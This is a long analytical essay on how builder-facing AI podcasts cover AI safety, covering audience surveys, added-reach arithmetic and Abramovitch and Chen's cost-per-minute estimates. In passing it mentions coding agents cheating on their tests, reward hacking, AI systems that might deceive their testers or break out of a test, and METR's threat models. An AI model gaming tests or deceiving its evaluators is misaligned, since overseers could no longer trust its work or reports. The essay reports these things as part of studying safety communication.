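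A guest from a safety organisation doesn't guarantee a conversation about safety, either. In Latent Space's *METR's Joel Becker on exponential Time Horizon Evals*, released on 27 February 2026, Wang and his co-host Alessio Fanelli interviewed a researcher from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Wang said the organisation seemed to have done much more evaluation than threat research and asked whether he had missed something.

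Becker pointed him to METR's report on GPT-5, which argues that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. He said this argument might stop working as models improved. Researchers would then have to rely more on what a model tends to do, and on whether the protections around it were good enough.

Fanelli asked whether METR's ideas about threats had changed since the days of GPT-2, when people talked about AI turning the world into a paperclip factory. Becker said that he was not an expert on that side of the work, but that METR had become less concerned about models setting themselves up on other computers. It was now more concerned that AI could speed up AI research so much that capabilities exploded inside one company, which he said could be destabilising "for all sorts of reasons that we could talk about". Fanelli replied, "let's talk about the ME side" (model evaluation),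 ending a chapter on threats that took up about two minutes of the 56-minute episode.

The hosts pressed Becker harder on METR's famous chart of AI progress, which tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. Fanelli asked how METR had picked the tasks, and which kinds would make the models look worse. Becker answered that the tasks were tidier than much real work, and that models would probably do worse on tasks that required vision. Wang asked why METR hadn't published a second chart showing how long the models themselves take. The hosts also asked whether METR should repeat its study in which AI had slowed programmers down. METR was already redoing it, but Becker said it had become hard to find programmers willing to do some of their tasks without AI.

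These are good questions, and the answers would help an engineer interpret claims about coding agents. The discussion also shows how safety research can become news about AI capabilities. METR chose tasks that would help it judge whether AI could automate AI research, but Fanelli said he mostly saw the chart on Twitter and in presentations to investors. In the episode notes, Latent Space complains that people neglect the chart's known biases in pursuit of "doomer chart porn". The statistical point is reasonable, but the joke may make listeners take the underlying worry less seriously.

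Two days later, The Cognitive Revolution published an interview with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. StationLM, a site with podcast transcripts and summaries, lists the interview's topics as safety evaluation, catastrophic risks, jailbreaking, biological threats and cybersecurity. The interview fell just outside the runs of episodes counted earlier, and it shows better than most what Labenz does differently when his guest is a safety researcher.

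No Priors' usual subjects are the furthest from safety. Its hosts, the start-up investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, interview engineers, researchers and founders. The podcast is billed as a "guide to the AI revolution", but its description doesn't specify an audience. Its list of big questions for guests includes how far away artificial general intelligence is, which markets AI might disrupt, and how society will change, but not whether people can control the technology. In July 2026, its guests included the chief executive of Booking.com and the founder of a nuclear power company.

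Guo and Gil sometimes invite people who work on safety. In 2025 they talked to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. They included the conversation in No Priors' *The Best of 2025 (So Far) with Sarah Guo and Elad Gil* (2025), an 18-minute compilation that also features the heads of a legal software company and a recruitment start-up, among others. It covers at least seven conversations, so each gets less than three minutes on average. Hendrycks's inclusion suggests that the hosts thought the subject would interest their audience, but it reveals little about how hard they challenged him.

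### Questions for people who run the laboratories

Interviewers can also ask about safety when they talk to the people who decide which models to train and release. The Dwarkesh Podcast is known for long, carefully prepared interviews of this kind. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, also interviews historians and economists, so the show is less clearly aimed at builders than Latent Space, but many of its AI episodes are technical enough for engineers.

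In February 2026, Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for 142 minutes. The description of Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) mentions training methods, the spread of AI through the economy, and Anthropic's path to profitability. None of the seven chapters in the official list has "alignment" or "safety" in its title. The closest is "Will regulations destroy the boons of AGI?", which lasts about 16 minutes and is a legitimate question, but one framed around the harm that rules might do. The next chapter, about 34 minutes long, is on why America and China can't both have extremely powerful AI.

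Patel seems to have pressed Amodei mainly on whether his forecasts were consistent with his business decisions. One chapter is about why Anthropic doesn't buy more computing power if artificial general intelligence is so close. Another, more than half an hour long, covers how AI companies will make a profit. Anthropic's annual revenue had grown from about $100 million in 2023 to $9 or $10 billion in 2025, according to a commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

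Their previous conversation, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* from 2023, was quite different. Patel spent 31 consecutive minutes on dangers and what to do about them, covering bioterrorism, cybersecurity, alignment, interpretability, whether safety researchers need to work on the largest models, and the difference between misuse and misalignment. The title included the word "Alignment". At the start of the 2026 interview, Patel asked what had changed most in three years, and Amodei began with how the technology had progressed.

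Two interviews don't show a trend across the podcast, and Patel may have brought up alignment in chapters on other topics, as Labenz's guests sometimes do. But someone who heard only the second interview would learn much more about Anthropic's finances than about how it tries to control its models. Leaders of other companies get similar business questions. When No Priors interviewed Jensen Huang of Nvidia in early 2026, the notes to *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models* highlighted productivity, jobs and whether AI was a financial bubble.

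People have disagreed about whether Patel counts as a safety communicator. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch, who distributes grants through the funding platform Manifund, tried to work out which AI safety videos did the most good for their cost. He and Austin Chen of Manifund argued for a while about whether to include Patel. Chen wanted to because Patel's channel reaches important people, but Abramovitch left him out because he thought very few of the videos were about AI safety.

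Abramovitch also informally asked a number of people to name AI safety YouTubers. Nearly everyone named Robert Miles first, who makes explanatory videos on the subject, and nobody named Patel. This supports Abramovitch if the question is how people think of Patel's channel. It's weak evidence about what viewers hear on it, because people asked to name safety YouTubers will think of those who present themselves that way. They might well forget Last Week in AI too, although Kurenkov and Harris have recently spent about two fifths of their time on policy and safety.

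Abramovitch did include The Cognitive Revolution, even though more than half of the 22 episodes counted earlier were mainly about products. His own method may be a better way to treat such podcasts. He multiplies the minutes people watch by separate scores for how influential the audience is, how well the video gets an important message across, and how far he agrees with that message. Chen's argument about the audience and Abramovitch's about the content could both be right, in which case Patel's channel would score high for its viewers and low for much of what they watch. Scoring individual episodes would also be fairer than scoring a whole channel, since Patel's 2023 interview with Amodei has far more about alignment than the one from 2026.

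| Podcast | Usual format | How safety comes up |
|---|---|---|
| The Cognitive Revolution | Long interviews, with highlights from live shows | Full episodes with safety researchers, and shorter passages in product interviews |
| Last Week in AI | Two hosts discuss the news | A regular "Policy & Safety" segment |
| Latent Space | Technical interviews for AI engineers | Mostly security and reliability, with occasional guests from safety organisations |
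| The MAD Podcast | Weekly interviews with founders and researchers | At length with some guests, hardly at all with others |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Very long interviews | Questions to laboratory leaders, with the amount varying greatly |
| No Priors | Interviews with founders, executives and researchers | An occasional guest's subject |

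## Do these podcasts reach builders whom safety-branded shows miss?

The Cognitive Revolution and Latent Space could spend hours on safety research and still reach almost nobody new, if the builders who listen already know about it from elsewhere. What matters here is added reach, meaning the listeners who hear safety material on a show and would not have met it otherwise. For builders, it is a simple product:

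added reach = listeners × share who are builders × share of those builders who would not otherwise have met the material

As an invented example, suppose that 20,000 people listen to an episode about safety, 60% of them are builders, and half of those builders already follow a safety source where they would have come across the same material. The episode reaches 12,000 builders, but its added reach is the 6,000 who don't follow a safety source.

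A host can estimate the size of an audience from downloads and find out the share of builders by asking people what they do for a living. But nobody has measured the last share for any of these podcasts, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of builders who would not otherwise have met the material | Added reach among 12,000 builders |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,200 |
| 25% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 6,000 |
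| 75% | 9,000 |
| 90% | 10,800 |

A figure for the whole audience would not be enough, because builders may differ from other listeners. For example, if 12,000 of 20,000 listeners were builders, and a third of the builders and three quarters of the rest followed a safety source, then half of all listeners would follow one. The podcasts would still reach 8,000 builders who didn't.

Counting everyone who starts an episode also overstates how many hear about safety, because many people stop before that part, especially when it comes as late as it did in Labenz's interview about OpenAI's health models. Episodes devoted to safety, meanwhile, have titles that attract people who already care about it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 builders play an interview with a safety researcher and 30% of them are new to the material. That episode reaches 3,000 new people. If 12,000 start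 a product interview, half are still listening when the host turns to safety, and 60% of those are new to it, the interview reaches 3,600. A few minutes in a conversation about software could therefore reach more new people than a whole episode on safety, although they would learn much less.

### Who listens to The Cognitive Revolution

The available audience figures come from people selling advertisements. The Cognitive Revolution's page for potential advertisers, *Sponsor Our Show*, lists the show's listeners as founders, investors, "avid technologists", executives, wealthy individuals and people who work in the media. Founders often count as builders, and the technologists presumably include engineers, but the page gives no percentages.

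An undated advertising listing, BuySellAds' *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, is more specific. It describes the audience as 88% male and 8% female, with 58% aged 28 to 44 and 42% in households earning more than $200,000 a year. It lists 55% of viewers as American. Neither source gives the share of engineers. The listing refers to "readers" in its age and income figures, so it's unclear whether these describe podcast listeners, newsletter subscribers or both.

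Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show whether listeners are builders who are new to safety or people who already work on it. A well-paid man of 35 could be an engineer at a start-up, an investor or a safety researcher at Anthropic. The figures do suggest that listeners have money and are probably well into their careers, which makes them attractive to advertisers and perhaps influential.

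BuySellAds also advertises more than 500,000 downloads a month. At about two episodes a week, that could come from around 57,000 people whose apps download every new episode. The number of people would be higher if most choose only some episodes, and lower if many of the downloads are of old ones. Some downloaded episodes may never be played.

It is even harder to estimate how many people the show reaches from its YouTube figures. By 1 December 2026, Pod Engine had counted about 20.5 million views, or roughly 50,000 per episode in the feed. But Labenz told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from the audio version, and Abramovitch mentioned in a discussion of his estimates that the show pays to promote its videos. Michaël Trazzi, who makes the safety channel The Inside View, objected that paid views can have little value if the viewers don't engage. Abramovitch replied that advertising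 may show people something they would not have seen otherwise. If he is right, promotion could increase added reach, but only if those viewers watch long enough to hear about safety.

The audience figures for other builder-facing podcasts have similar problems. Latent Space claims more than 10 million readers and listeners in 2025, but that total combines newsletter and podcast audiences and probably counts many people more than once. Using it as the number of listeners in the calculation would be a mistake.

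### What builders choose to follow

Surveys of builders avoid some of these problems because the respondents are not all fans of one show. Barr Yaron, a partner at the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, runs an annual survey of people who build with AI. The 2025 edition, which she presented in *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025), had 500 respondents, most commonly software engineers and AI engineers. They could choose any number of podcasts and newsletters that they "actively learn something from" at least monthly. Yaron listed the ten most popular of each, and Latent Space was first on both lists.

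This is good evidence that Latent Space reaches builders, but not that it is the most popular podcast among builders in general. Yaron acknowledged some bias because she ran the survey in partnership with Latent Space. Many respondents were also at the conference where she presented the results, which Latent Space host Shawn Wang helped organise. People who had never heard of him were therefore much less likely to answer.

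Asking people what they learn from may also favour builder-facing shows, since people might feel that they learn from a podcast about coding agents but listen to a debate about human extinction for other reasons. Because Yaron ranked each podcast separately, her list can't show how many people who chose Latent Space also follow a safety-branded show. A safety podcast could be popular with Latent Space's listeners and still miss the top ten, or it could make the top ten because of people who listen to no other podcast.

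The latest edition has about twice as many respondents. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* describes 1,053 responses that Notion, Amplify and the web hosting company Vercel collected between 16 May and 15 June 2026. Founders and chief technology officers made up 23%, AI engineers 19%, and product managers 9%. About 68% worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people, according to Yaron's *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (2026). These are the kind of builders in question, but neither Notion's account nor Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) ranks podcasts.

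The 2026 survey gives some idea of how much attention builders pay to safety at work. When asked to choose up to three things they monitor most closely once a product is in use, 15% included violations of safety or company policy, compared with 48% for cost and 56% for the quality of the results. Among those using agents, the share whose agents could change data rose from 52% to 90% in a year, according to Notion's figures. Many builders' work could therefore benefit from safety research.

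The respondents may still have heard of AI safety. An engineer may know about reward hacking and still spend the day watching costs, because that is what the company needs. Two thirds of the respondents expected a leading laboratory to declare within five years that it had reached artificial general intelligence, so ambitious claims about AI are hardly new to them. The published results don't show whether they have also met the arguments about losing control of such a system.

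Devographics' *State of AI 2025* (2025), a survey of web developers, also included the question "Which podcasts do you listen to in order to learn about AI?" It had separate questions about newsletters, video creators and people on social media. These help measure added reach, because someone who never listens to a safety podcast may still read about AI safety every day.

State of CSS's *Resources* (2026), a survey of people who work on the appearance of websites, asked respondents to type in the programming podcasts they listen to. They named Syntax, a web development show, most often. Some of these people presumably also build AI products, and they may get their professional news from a podcast like Syntax. AI podcasts for builders would miss them, just as safety-branded shows do.

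### Fifty people in San Francisco

Abramovitch's poll to decide which channels counted as AI safety YouTubers has the opposite bias to Yaron's survey. He asked about 50 people questions such as who their favourite AI safety creator was and which AI safety YouTubers they watched. He messaged four people who worked in safety and met the other 46 or so around Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, and at a social gathering called Taco Tuesday.

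Abramovitch reported that The Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context, a video channel run by 80,000 Hours, were the most popular answers after Robert Miles. The Cognitive Revolution ranked this high even though many of its episodes are about software companies. But Abramovitch acknowledged that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety, so his results are weak evidence of whom the show reaches.

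The poll surveyed people near the safety community about which channels they knew. Measuring added reach would require asking builders who listen to the show what else they know about safety. Even if all 50 people had named The Cognitive Revolution, we would learn nothing about the thousands of listeners who have never been to Mox. Those 50 would also be the least likely to add to its reach, since anyone who can name a few AI safety creators has already found the subject.

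Trazzi made a related objection to how Abramovitch scored audiences. He argued that even if valuable viewers tend to watch Miles, his audience may not be made up mostly of such people. Similarly, many people in safety may know Labenz's podcast but make up only a small part of its audience. The poll is good evidence that they respect him, which probably helps him get guests, but it can't measure the podcast's reach outside that group.

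Abramovitch also said in the discussion that much of Miles's audience came from Computerphile, a popular YouTube channel about computing, and consisted largely of young people interested in science and technology. Trazzi said he had met quite a few people in safety programmes and organisations who had discovered the field through The Inside View. Some builders who hear about safety from Labenz might therefore have eventually found it through a safety-branded show, and an estimate of added reach would have to exclude them.

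### Separate audiences or the same people

The best sign that the show brings safety research to builders is a post Wang wrote in October 2023, just after Labenz gave an hour-long summary of recent papers on safety and on the inner workings of AI models. In the post, which The Cognitive Revolution displays to advertisers, Wang called it one of the best research summaries he had heard and said it included "some others i hadnt heard of". Wang follows research for a living, so if some of the papers were new to him, many of his listeners probably hadn't heard of them either.

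But Wang already knew about the field, including the best-known paper in the summary, which was from Anthropic. He learned a few more findings, which is useful to an engineer but different from hearing for the first time that AI systems might deceive the people who test them. Any estimate of added reach has to specify whether it counts builders who are new to a particular paper or those who are new to the whole subject. The first share could easily be 90%, while the second might be 10%.

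In January 2024, Chris Anderson, a former Wired editor who later founded a drone company, named Latent Space, The Cognitive Revolution and No Priors as the best AI podcasts. He thought the best hosts were technical experts, and he did not mention safety. People near the safety community considered Labenz's show a safety channel, while Anderson grouped it with two podcasts for builders and investors, which suggests that it has at least some listeners of each kind. Still, Anderson's post and Wang's both appear on a page meant to attract sponsors, and its creators had no reason to include unfavorable posts.

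Rephonic, a podcast directory that sells audience data, lists five shows whose audiences are similar to that of The Cognitive Revolution: No Priors, Machine Learning Street Talk, Dwarkesh Podcast, This Day in AI and Practical AI. None of them is safety-branded. However, the list has no numbers, and if it reflects how many subscribers the shows have in common, it will favour large podcasts. A small safety podcast could miss the top five even if all its listeners also subscribed to The Cognitive Revolution.

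The Cognitive Revolution also has many links to the safety community. Labenz has republished one of Trazzi's interviews from The Inside View and episodes of Doom Debates, including a debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball over whether to ban superintelligence. The show's notes for Ben Todd's episode link to the 80,000 Hours website, METR's research and several other safety organisations. Some people who liked Labenz as a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast or Consistently Candid probably subscribed to his show.

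These links are stronger evidence that the podcasts share material than that they share listeners. When Labenz republishes a debate from Doom Debates, a builder who has never heard of that show can come across the debate. Cross-posting would have little point if both podcasts had the same subscribers. 80,000 Hours has also offered free career advice specifically to Cognitive Revolution listeners, in a notice listed on MyPodcastData. It presumably expected to reach new people there, although it may also have wanted to remind those who already knew of it.

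Guest appearances are more likely to make the audiences overlap, because some of the people who come to hear a guest they already follow keep listening. After nearly four years of such exchanges, a fair number of Labenz's listeners must know the safety-branded shows. His podcast seems likely to reach some builders whom those shows miss, and very likely to introduce specific research to many more. The evidence doesn't support a guess of 50% over 20% for the share of his listeners who are new to AI safety.

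### How to measure the missing share

A listener survey could settle much of this, but Labenz shouldn't recruit for it only on his own podcast, because his keenest listeners would be the most likely to reply. Yaron's annual survey would be a better place to start, as it already includes many founders and engineers. The organisers could add people from a commercial survey panel to reach builders with no connection to Latent Space or its conferences.

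The survey would first ask people what they build and whether they do it as their job. It would then list builder-facing and safety-branded podcasts in random order and ask which ones they had listened to in the past month, with room to add others. Like the Devographics questionnaire, it would ask separately about newsletters, videos and social media. This would show how many builders who listen to The Cognitive Revolution have no regular source of safety news.

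The sources people follow are only a rough guide to the ideas they have encountered, so the survey should also ask about particular findings and arguments. These could include Goodfire's discovery that signals inside a model can reveal cheating, and the case for an international pause on self-improving AI. Respondents would say whether they had heard of each one, where they first heard of it, and where they had come across it since. The list should include one made-up finding to show how many people claim to recognise everything.

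Even honest answers would exaggerate the podcast's contribution, because someone who first heard about a paper from Labenz on Monday might have read about it on Tuesday anyway. To allow for this, researchers could survey listeners and similar builders who don't listen, once before an episode comes out and again a month later. Suppose awareness of a paper rises from 20% to 60% among those who heard the episode, and from 10% to 25% among the others. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the 25-point difference between the increases is a reasonable estimate of the share of listeners who knew about the paper only because of the episode. Among 12,000 builders, that would be an added reach of 3,000.

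The main practical difficulty is finding enough listeners. If one builder in ten listened to The Cognitive Revolution, a survey of 1,000 builders would include about 100 listeners. A result of 50% would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the added reach in the original example could range from 4,800 to 7,200. With 400 listeners, the range would narrow to between 5,400 and 6,600. The comparison over time would need even more people, so it would make sense for several podcasts to run the survey together.

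## Does hearing about safety on these shows change what builders think or do?

A listener who has tried Labenz's product recommendations for two years knows how reliable they are, and may take his warnings more seriously than those of an unfamiliar campaigner. He also describes dangers in terms that engineers use at work. An engineer who hears about a coding agent cheating on its tests may have seen one do it that week. And because safety comes up in conversations about software, people hear about it without choosing a programme about human extinction.

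Advertisers seem to believe that the hosts of long shows can influence people. In the discussion under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, said podcasters can charge much more per view than ordinary YouTubers. Views of short clips are worth roughly 10 to 100 times less than views of long videos. He said people who make short clips struggle to get viewers to buy a product or join an online group, let alone a protest. This is decent evidence that listeners act on what hosts tell them, but buying software is much easier than changing your mind about the industry that pays you.

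There are also good reasons to expect little effect. The hosts often spend only a few minutes on the safety argument, as when Latent Space moved on from METR's threat research after about two minutes. The host's enthusiasm for AI is persuasive too. A founder who hears Labenz worry about losing control of AI and then recommend a new agent could conclude that it is fine to be very worried and keep building as before. Labenz more or less believes this about today's models, and listeners who trust his warnings will trust his reassurances too.

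### What convinces machine learning researchers

The closest experiments and surveys are about machine learning researchers, not podcast listeners. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 of them to read or watch introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. The favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Participants generally preferred technical material written by and for people in their field to philosophical arguments.

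Steinhardt, quoted in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes this difference as one between engineering and philosophical approaches. People who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems that are already serious or likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced systems, and are willing to use thought experiments that no current system could act out. Builder-facing podcasts mostly take the engineering approach. Labenz's example of Sakana's cheating software fits it, while Duvenaud's monkeys and bananas are closer to the philosophical approach.

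A talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, also did well. It was about what AI researchers think, so the audience may have cared more about the subject than the speaker's job. That is encouraging for Labenz, who is an entrepreneur. But 28 is a small sample, and people can rate a talk highly without being persuaded by it. The study is also old for the field, since researchers in 2022 had to imagine an AI system breaking out of a test and by 2026 could read about one in the news.

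In February and March 2022, Gates had tried persuasion in person, interviewing 97 machine learning researchers and asking what they thought of the standard arguments about AI risk. Five or six months later, 82 of them answered a follow-up email. Forty-two said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 said it had led them to do anything new at work. None of those 12 were among the 13 who had seemed interested in moving into alignment research.

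These figures may well be too high as estimates of what a podcast episode could do. The researchers had to answer the arguments themselves, which takes more thought than listening, and they were reporting back to the person who had interviewed them. There was also no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds anyway. But each researcher had only one conversation, and a podcast listener can hear dozens.

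### Familiarity with safety research

Field's survey is more recent and includes some builders. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics. Eighteen worked in industry, and about ten were safety researchers, most of whom Field had reached through a fellowship he attended. He asked how well they knew four ideas from safety research:

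| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (systems with different goals seeking the same things, such as staying switched on) | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

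The abstract describes the 21% as the experts who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which understates what the others knew. Even so, most of these experts knew little about some of the main ideas behind concerns about AI safety. A podcast could easily help with that. OpenAI's Karan Singhal spent much of a 13-minute chapter of The Cognitive Revolution on scalable oversight, probably longer than many AI experts have spent on it.

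People in the sample who knew more about safety research tended to be more concerned about AI. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample also knew the terms and were very worried, so they account for some of the pattern. The pattern is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other.

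Field also ran a small experiment that tests cause and effect more directly. He randomly gave each participant one of four short readings: a piece on alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies; part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic forecast *Situational Awareness*; or a WIRED article on AI that avoided existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They liked Russell's piece best. Overall, they became slightly more concerned, but no reading had a statistically significant effect. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

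This is evidence that one short argument is unlikely to change an expert's mind. It doesn't rule out a modest effect, because only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each, and the readings took less than five minutes. The experiment also didn't test what happens when someone hears related points from a familiar host every week for a year.

The answers from industry suggest which messages builders would accept most easily. On a scale from one to five, where five is strong agreement, industry respondents averaged 3.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. But industry respondents averaged only 1.86 for the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, lower than the safety researchers' 2.14. With at most 18 people, these averages could be well off, but they fit what the podcasts do. Engineers seem quite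 willing to hear that agents need better tests and tighter permissions, and much less willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.

People may also agree that a risk is important without thinking about it much. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", describes a much larger survey in which over 4,000 researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The two results are compatible because people were asked directly about catastrophic risks in Field's survey but had to bring them up themselves in the larger one. Podcasts that mention safety regularly might change which worries people bring up themselves before changing what they agree with when asked.

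### What is a minute of viewing worth?

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's estimate of September 2025 is the most serious attempt to put a value on this kind of communication. They wanted something that donors could compare across projects, as health charities compare the cost of a year of healthy life. They settled on the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × agreement

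The first three factors give the total time people spent watching. Abramovitch used creators' own figures where he had them. Otherwise, he took views and lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watched 33% of each video on average. The last three factors are judgments, and he gave The Cognitive Revolution these scores:

| Factor | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | How influential the viewers are, where a random person anywhere in the world scores 1 | 6 |
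| Fidelity | How important the message is and how well the video conveys it, where an average Robert Miles video scores 1 | 0.5 |
| Agreement | How close the message is to what the evaluator most wants to say, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |

The 0.8 for agreement is an inference. Trazzi complained that Labenz's overall weight was 12 times that of his own channel, which was 0.2, so Labenz's was 2.4. Dividing that by 3, the product of audience and fidelity, gives about 0.8.

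Suppose 10,000 people watch a 100-minute episode. If they watch 33% of it on average, that makes 330,000 minutes, and multiplying by 2.4 gives 792,000 adjusted minutes. If they watch only 12%, the adjusted total is 288,000.

Abramovitch then divided by cost. Labenz told him that the show had cost about $500,000 over the previous couple of years, half for production and half for Labenz's salary. Abramovitch thought that someone with Labenz's experience could earn more elsewhere, so he valued Labenz's time at $250,000 a year, which raised the total to $750,000. He then subtracted the show's revenue of about $500,000, because it had come from viewers and sponsors rather than donors, leaving a net cost of $250,000.

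The choice between full and net cost matters as much as the share watched. At about 200 episodes in two years, each would cost $3,750 in full or $1,250 after revenue. For the invented episode above, that gives:

| Share watched | Adjusted minutes per dollar, full cost | Adjusted minutes per dollar, net cost |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 211 | 634 |
| 12% | 77 | 230 |

Using net cost makes sense for a donor, who would only have to cover the gap between spending and revenue. But it produces odd results as a show approaches profitability. If the podcast had earned $700,000, its net cost would have been $50,000 and its score five times as high, with no extra viewing. If it had made a profit, its score would have been negative. Abramovitch acknowledged that the show's revenue "somewhat breaks" his formula and said he was open to changing the figures.

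He concluded that The Cognitive Revolution and Spartz's channel, AI Species, were among the most cost-effective, along with well-made videos of five to 30 minutes. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, he estimated that a dollar could buy about eight minutes of viewing if spent on YouTube promotion, or ten if spent paying people the average global income to watch.

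Michael Dickens, who commented on the post, published a recount with views per dollar for ten channels and a score that combined views with minutes. With the minutes and cost that Abramovitch gave for Miles, these figures imply about 240 minutes per dollar for The Cognitive Revolution before any weighting, or nearly 600 after multiplying by 2.4. This estimate is only rough, because it is well above the range Abramovitch gave for good channels and he was still revising the data as creators replied.

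### The argument over the estimate

Trazzi thought 33% was far too high for podcasts, because people had watched an average of only 12% of his own most popular ones. Figures from 80,000 Hours support him. Viewers watched 29% of its polished film about the AI 2027 forecast and 35% of another about Elon Musk's chatbot, and both are much shorter than a typical episode of Labenz's show. Abramovitch replied to Trazzi that he had started working out how the share watched varies with length, but stopped when creators began sending him real data.

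Labenz was one of those creators, so this objection probably makes little difference to his score. Dickens's figures imply that the average view of The Cognitive Revolution lasted about ten minutes, or around 10% of a 100-minute episode, which is close to Trazzi's 12%. Many viewers therefore probably miss any safety discussion in the second hour, although a few could be watching whole episodes while many others leave almost at once.

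Paid promotion can distort the estimate more seriously. By the figures Abramovitch quoted, a paid view costs about three cents and lasts about 15 seconds. If the formula assumed each of these viewers watched a third of a 100-minute episode, a dollar of advertising would count as 1,100 minutes of viewing instead of eight. Trazzi suggested looking for videos with suspiciously few likes, such as 50 for 20,000 views. Abramovitch answered that he had counted promotion as a cost, and that advertisements do not work very well unless people also want to watch the video. Chen agreed that advertisements reach less engaged people by default, and said the question was how much to adjust for this. The problem is worst for channels that sent no data, because when real viewing times are used, people who leave after 15 seconds add very little.

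The subjective weights are harder to defend. Labenz had republished one of Trazzi's interviews, so Trazzi asked how the same sort of content could be worth 12 times as much on one channel as on the other. He gave his own channel a weight of 2.7, slightly above Labenz's. Abramovitch said people should consider each factor separately, and that he had published the spreadsheet so they could enter their own numbers. That makes the method transparent, but the ranking still depends heavily on who fills in the spreadsheet. Trazzi had an obvious interest in a higher score, though at least one other commenter agreed that 0.2 was unreasonably low.

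The audience score of 6 may be too low for Labenz. Abramovitch and Chen considered using income as a rough guide, which would give the average American a score of about 7, and many of Labenz's listeners seem to earn much more than the average American. But Abramovitch and Chen also said they would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami, so high incomes alone wouldn't justify a higher score.

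The fidelity score is more doubtful because the show covers so many subjects. A score of 0.5 means that Abramovitch would trade two minutes of The Cognitive Revolution for one minute of Miles's videos. If half the viewing time goes to product interviews that teach nothing about safety, the other half would have to be as good as Miles's videos for the channel to average 0.5. Some of it may be, but a single score for the whole channel can't show which parts.

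Dickens also questioned whether minutes should count equally, since the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters much less than the first. Abramovitch thought the decline was slight, and asked when anyone had last done something because of a one-minute video. When Dickens counted views per dollar instead, The Cognitive Revolution came fifth of the ten channels with 23, far behind Trazzi's short TikTok clips with 217. Both arguments have some force. An engineer probably can't understand reward hacking from a 20-second clip, but under the formula one fan who hears 100 episodes counts as much as 100 people who each hear one. Podcasts depend on devoted fans, so they benefit more than most from counting minutes equally.

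Leaving out audio has the opposite effect. Since audio brings Labenz more engagement than YouTube, the estimate probably misses a large part of the show's audience. Abramovitch planned to analyse audio next but said the data was hard to get. Including audio could easily double the total, and builders who listen while commuting may hear more of each episode than people who click on a video.

### From attention to action

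Even a perfect count of minutes would only measure attention. One commenter compared it to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. People still use the figures to attract interest. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 AI safety video creators as an "opportunity for attention arbitrage", based on about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. That attention is cheap, but its value depends on what viewers do afterwards.

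Researchers can measure changes in belief. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, described surveys in which an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing an article or video, and still held the new view later. The public may be easier to persuade than people who build AI, and Field's experiment with experts found much less change. But the same method would work for a podcast. Researchers could play some builders an episode by Labenz and others a comparable interview without the safety material, then ask both groups about their views a month later.

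Viewers' actions are easier to count when they are asked to do one specific thing. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) cites a video in which the YouTube channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between Rational Animations, a larger channel, and the campaign group ControlAI had about 1.4 million views but seems to have produced far fewer emails. Trazzi thinks the smaller channel did better because sending an email was the whole point of its video.

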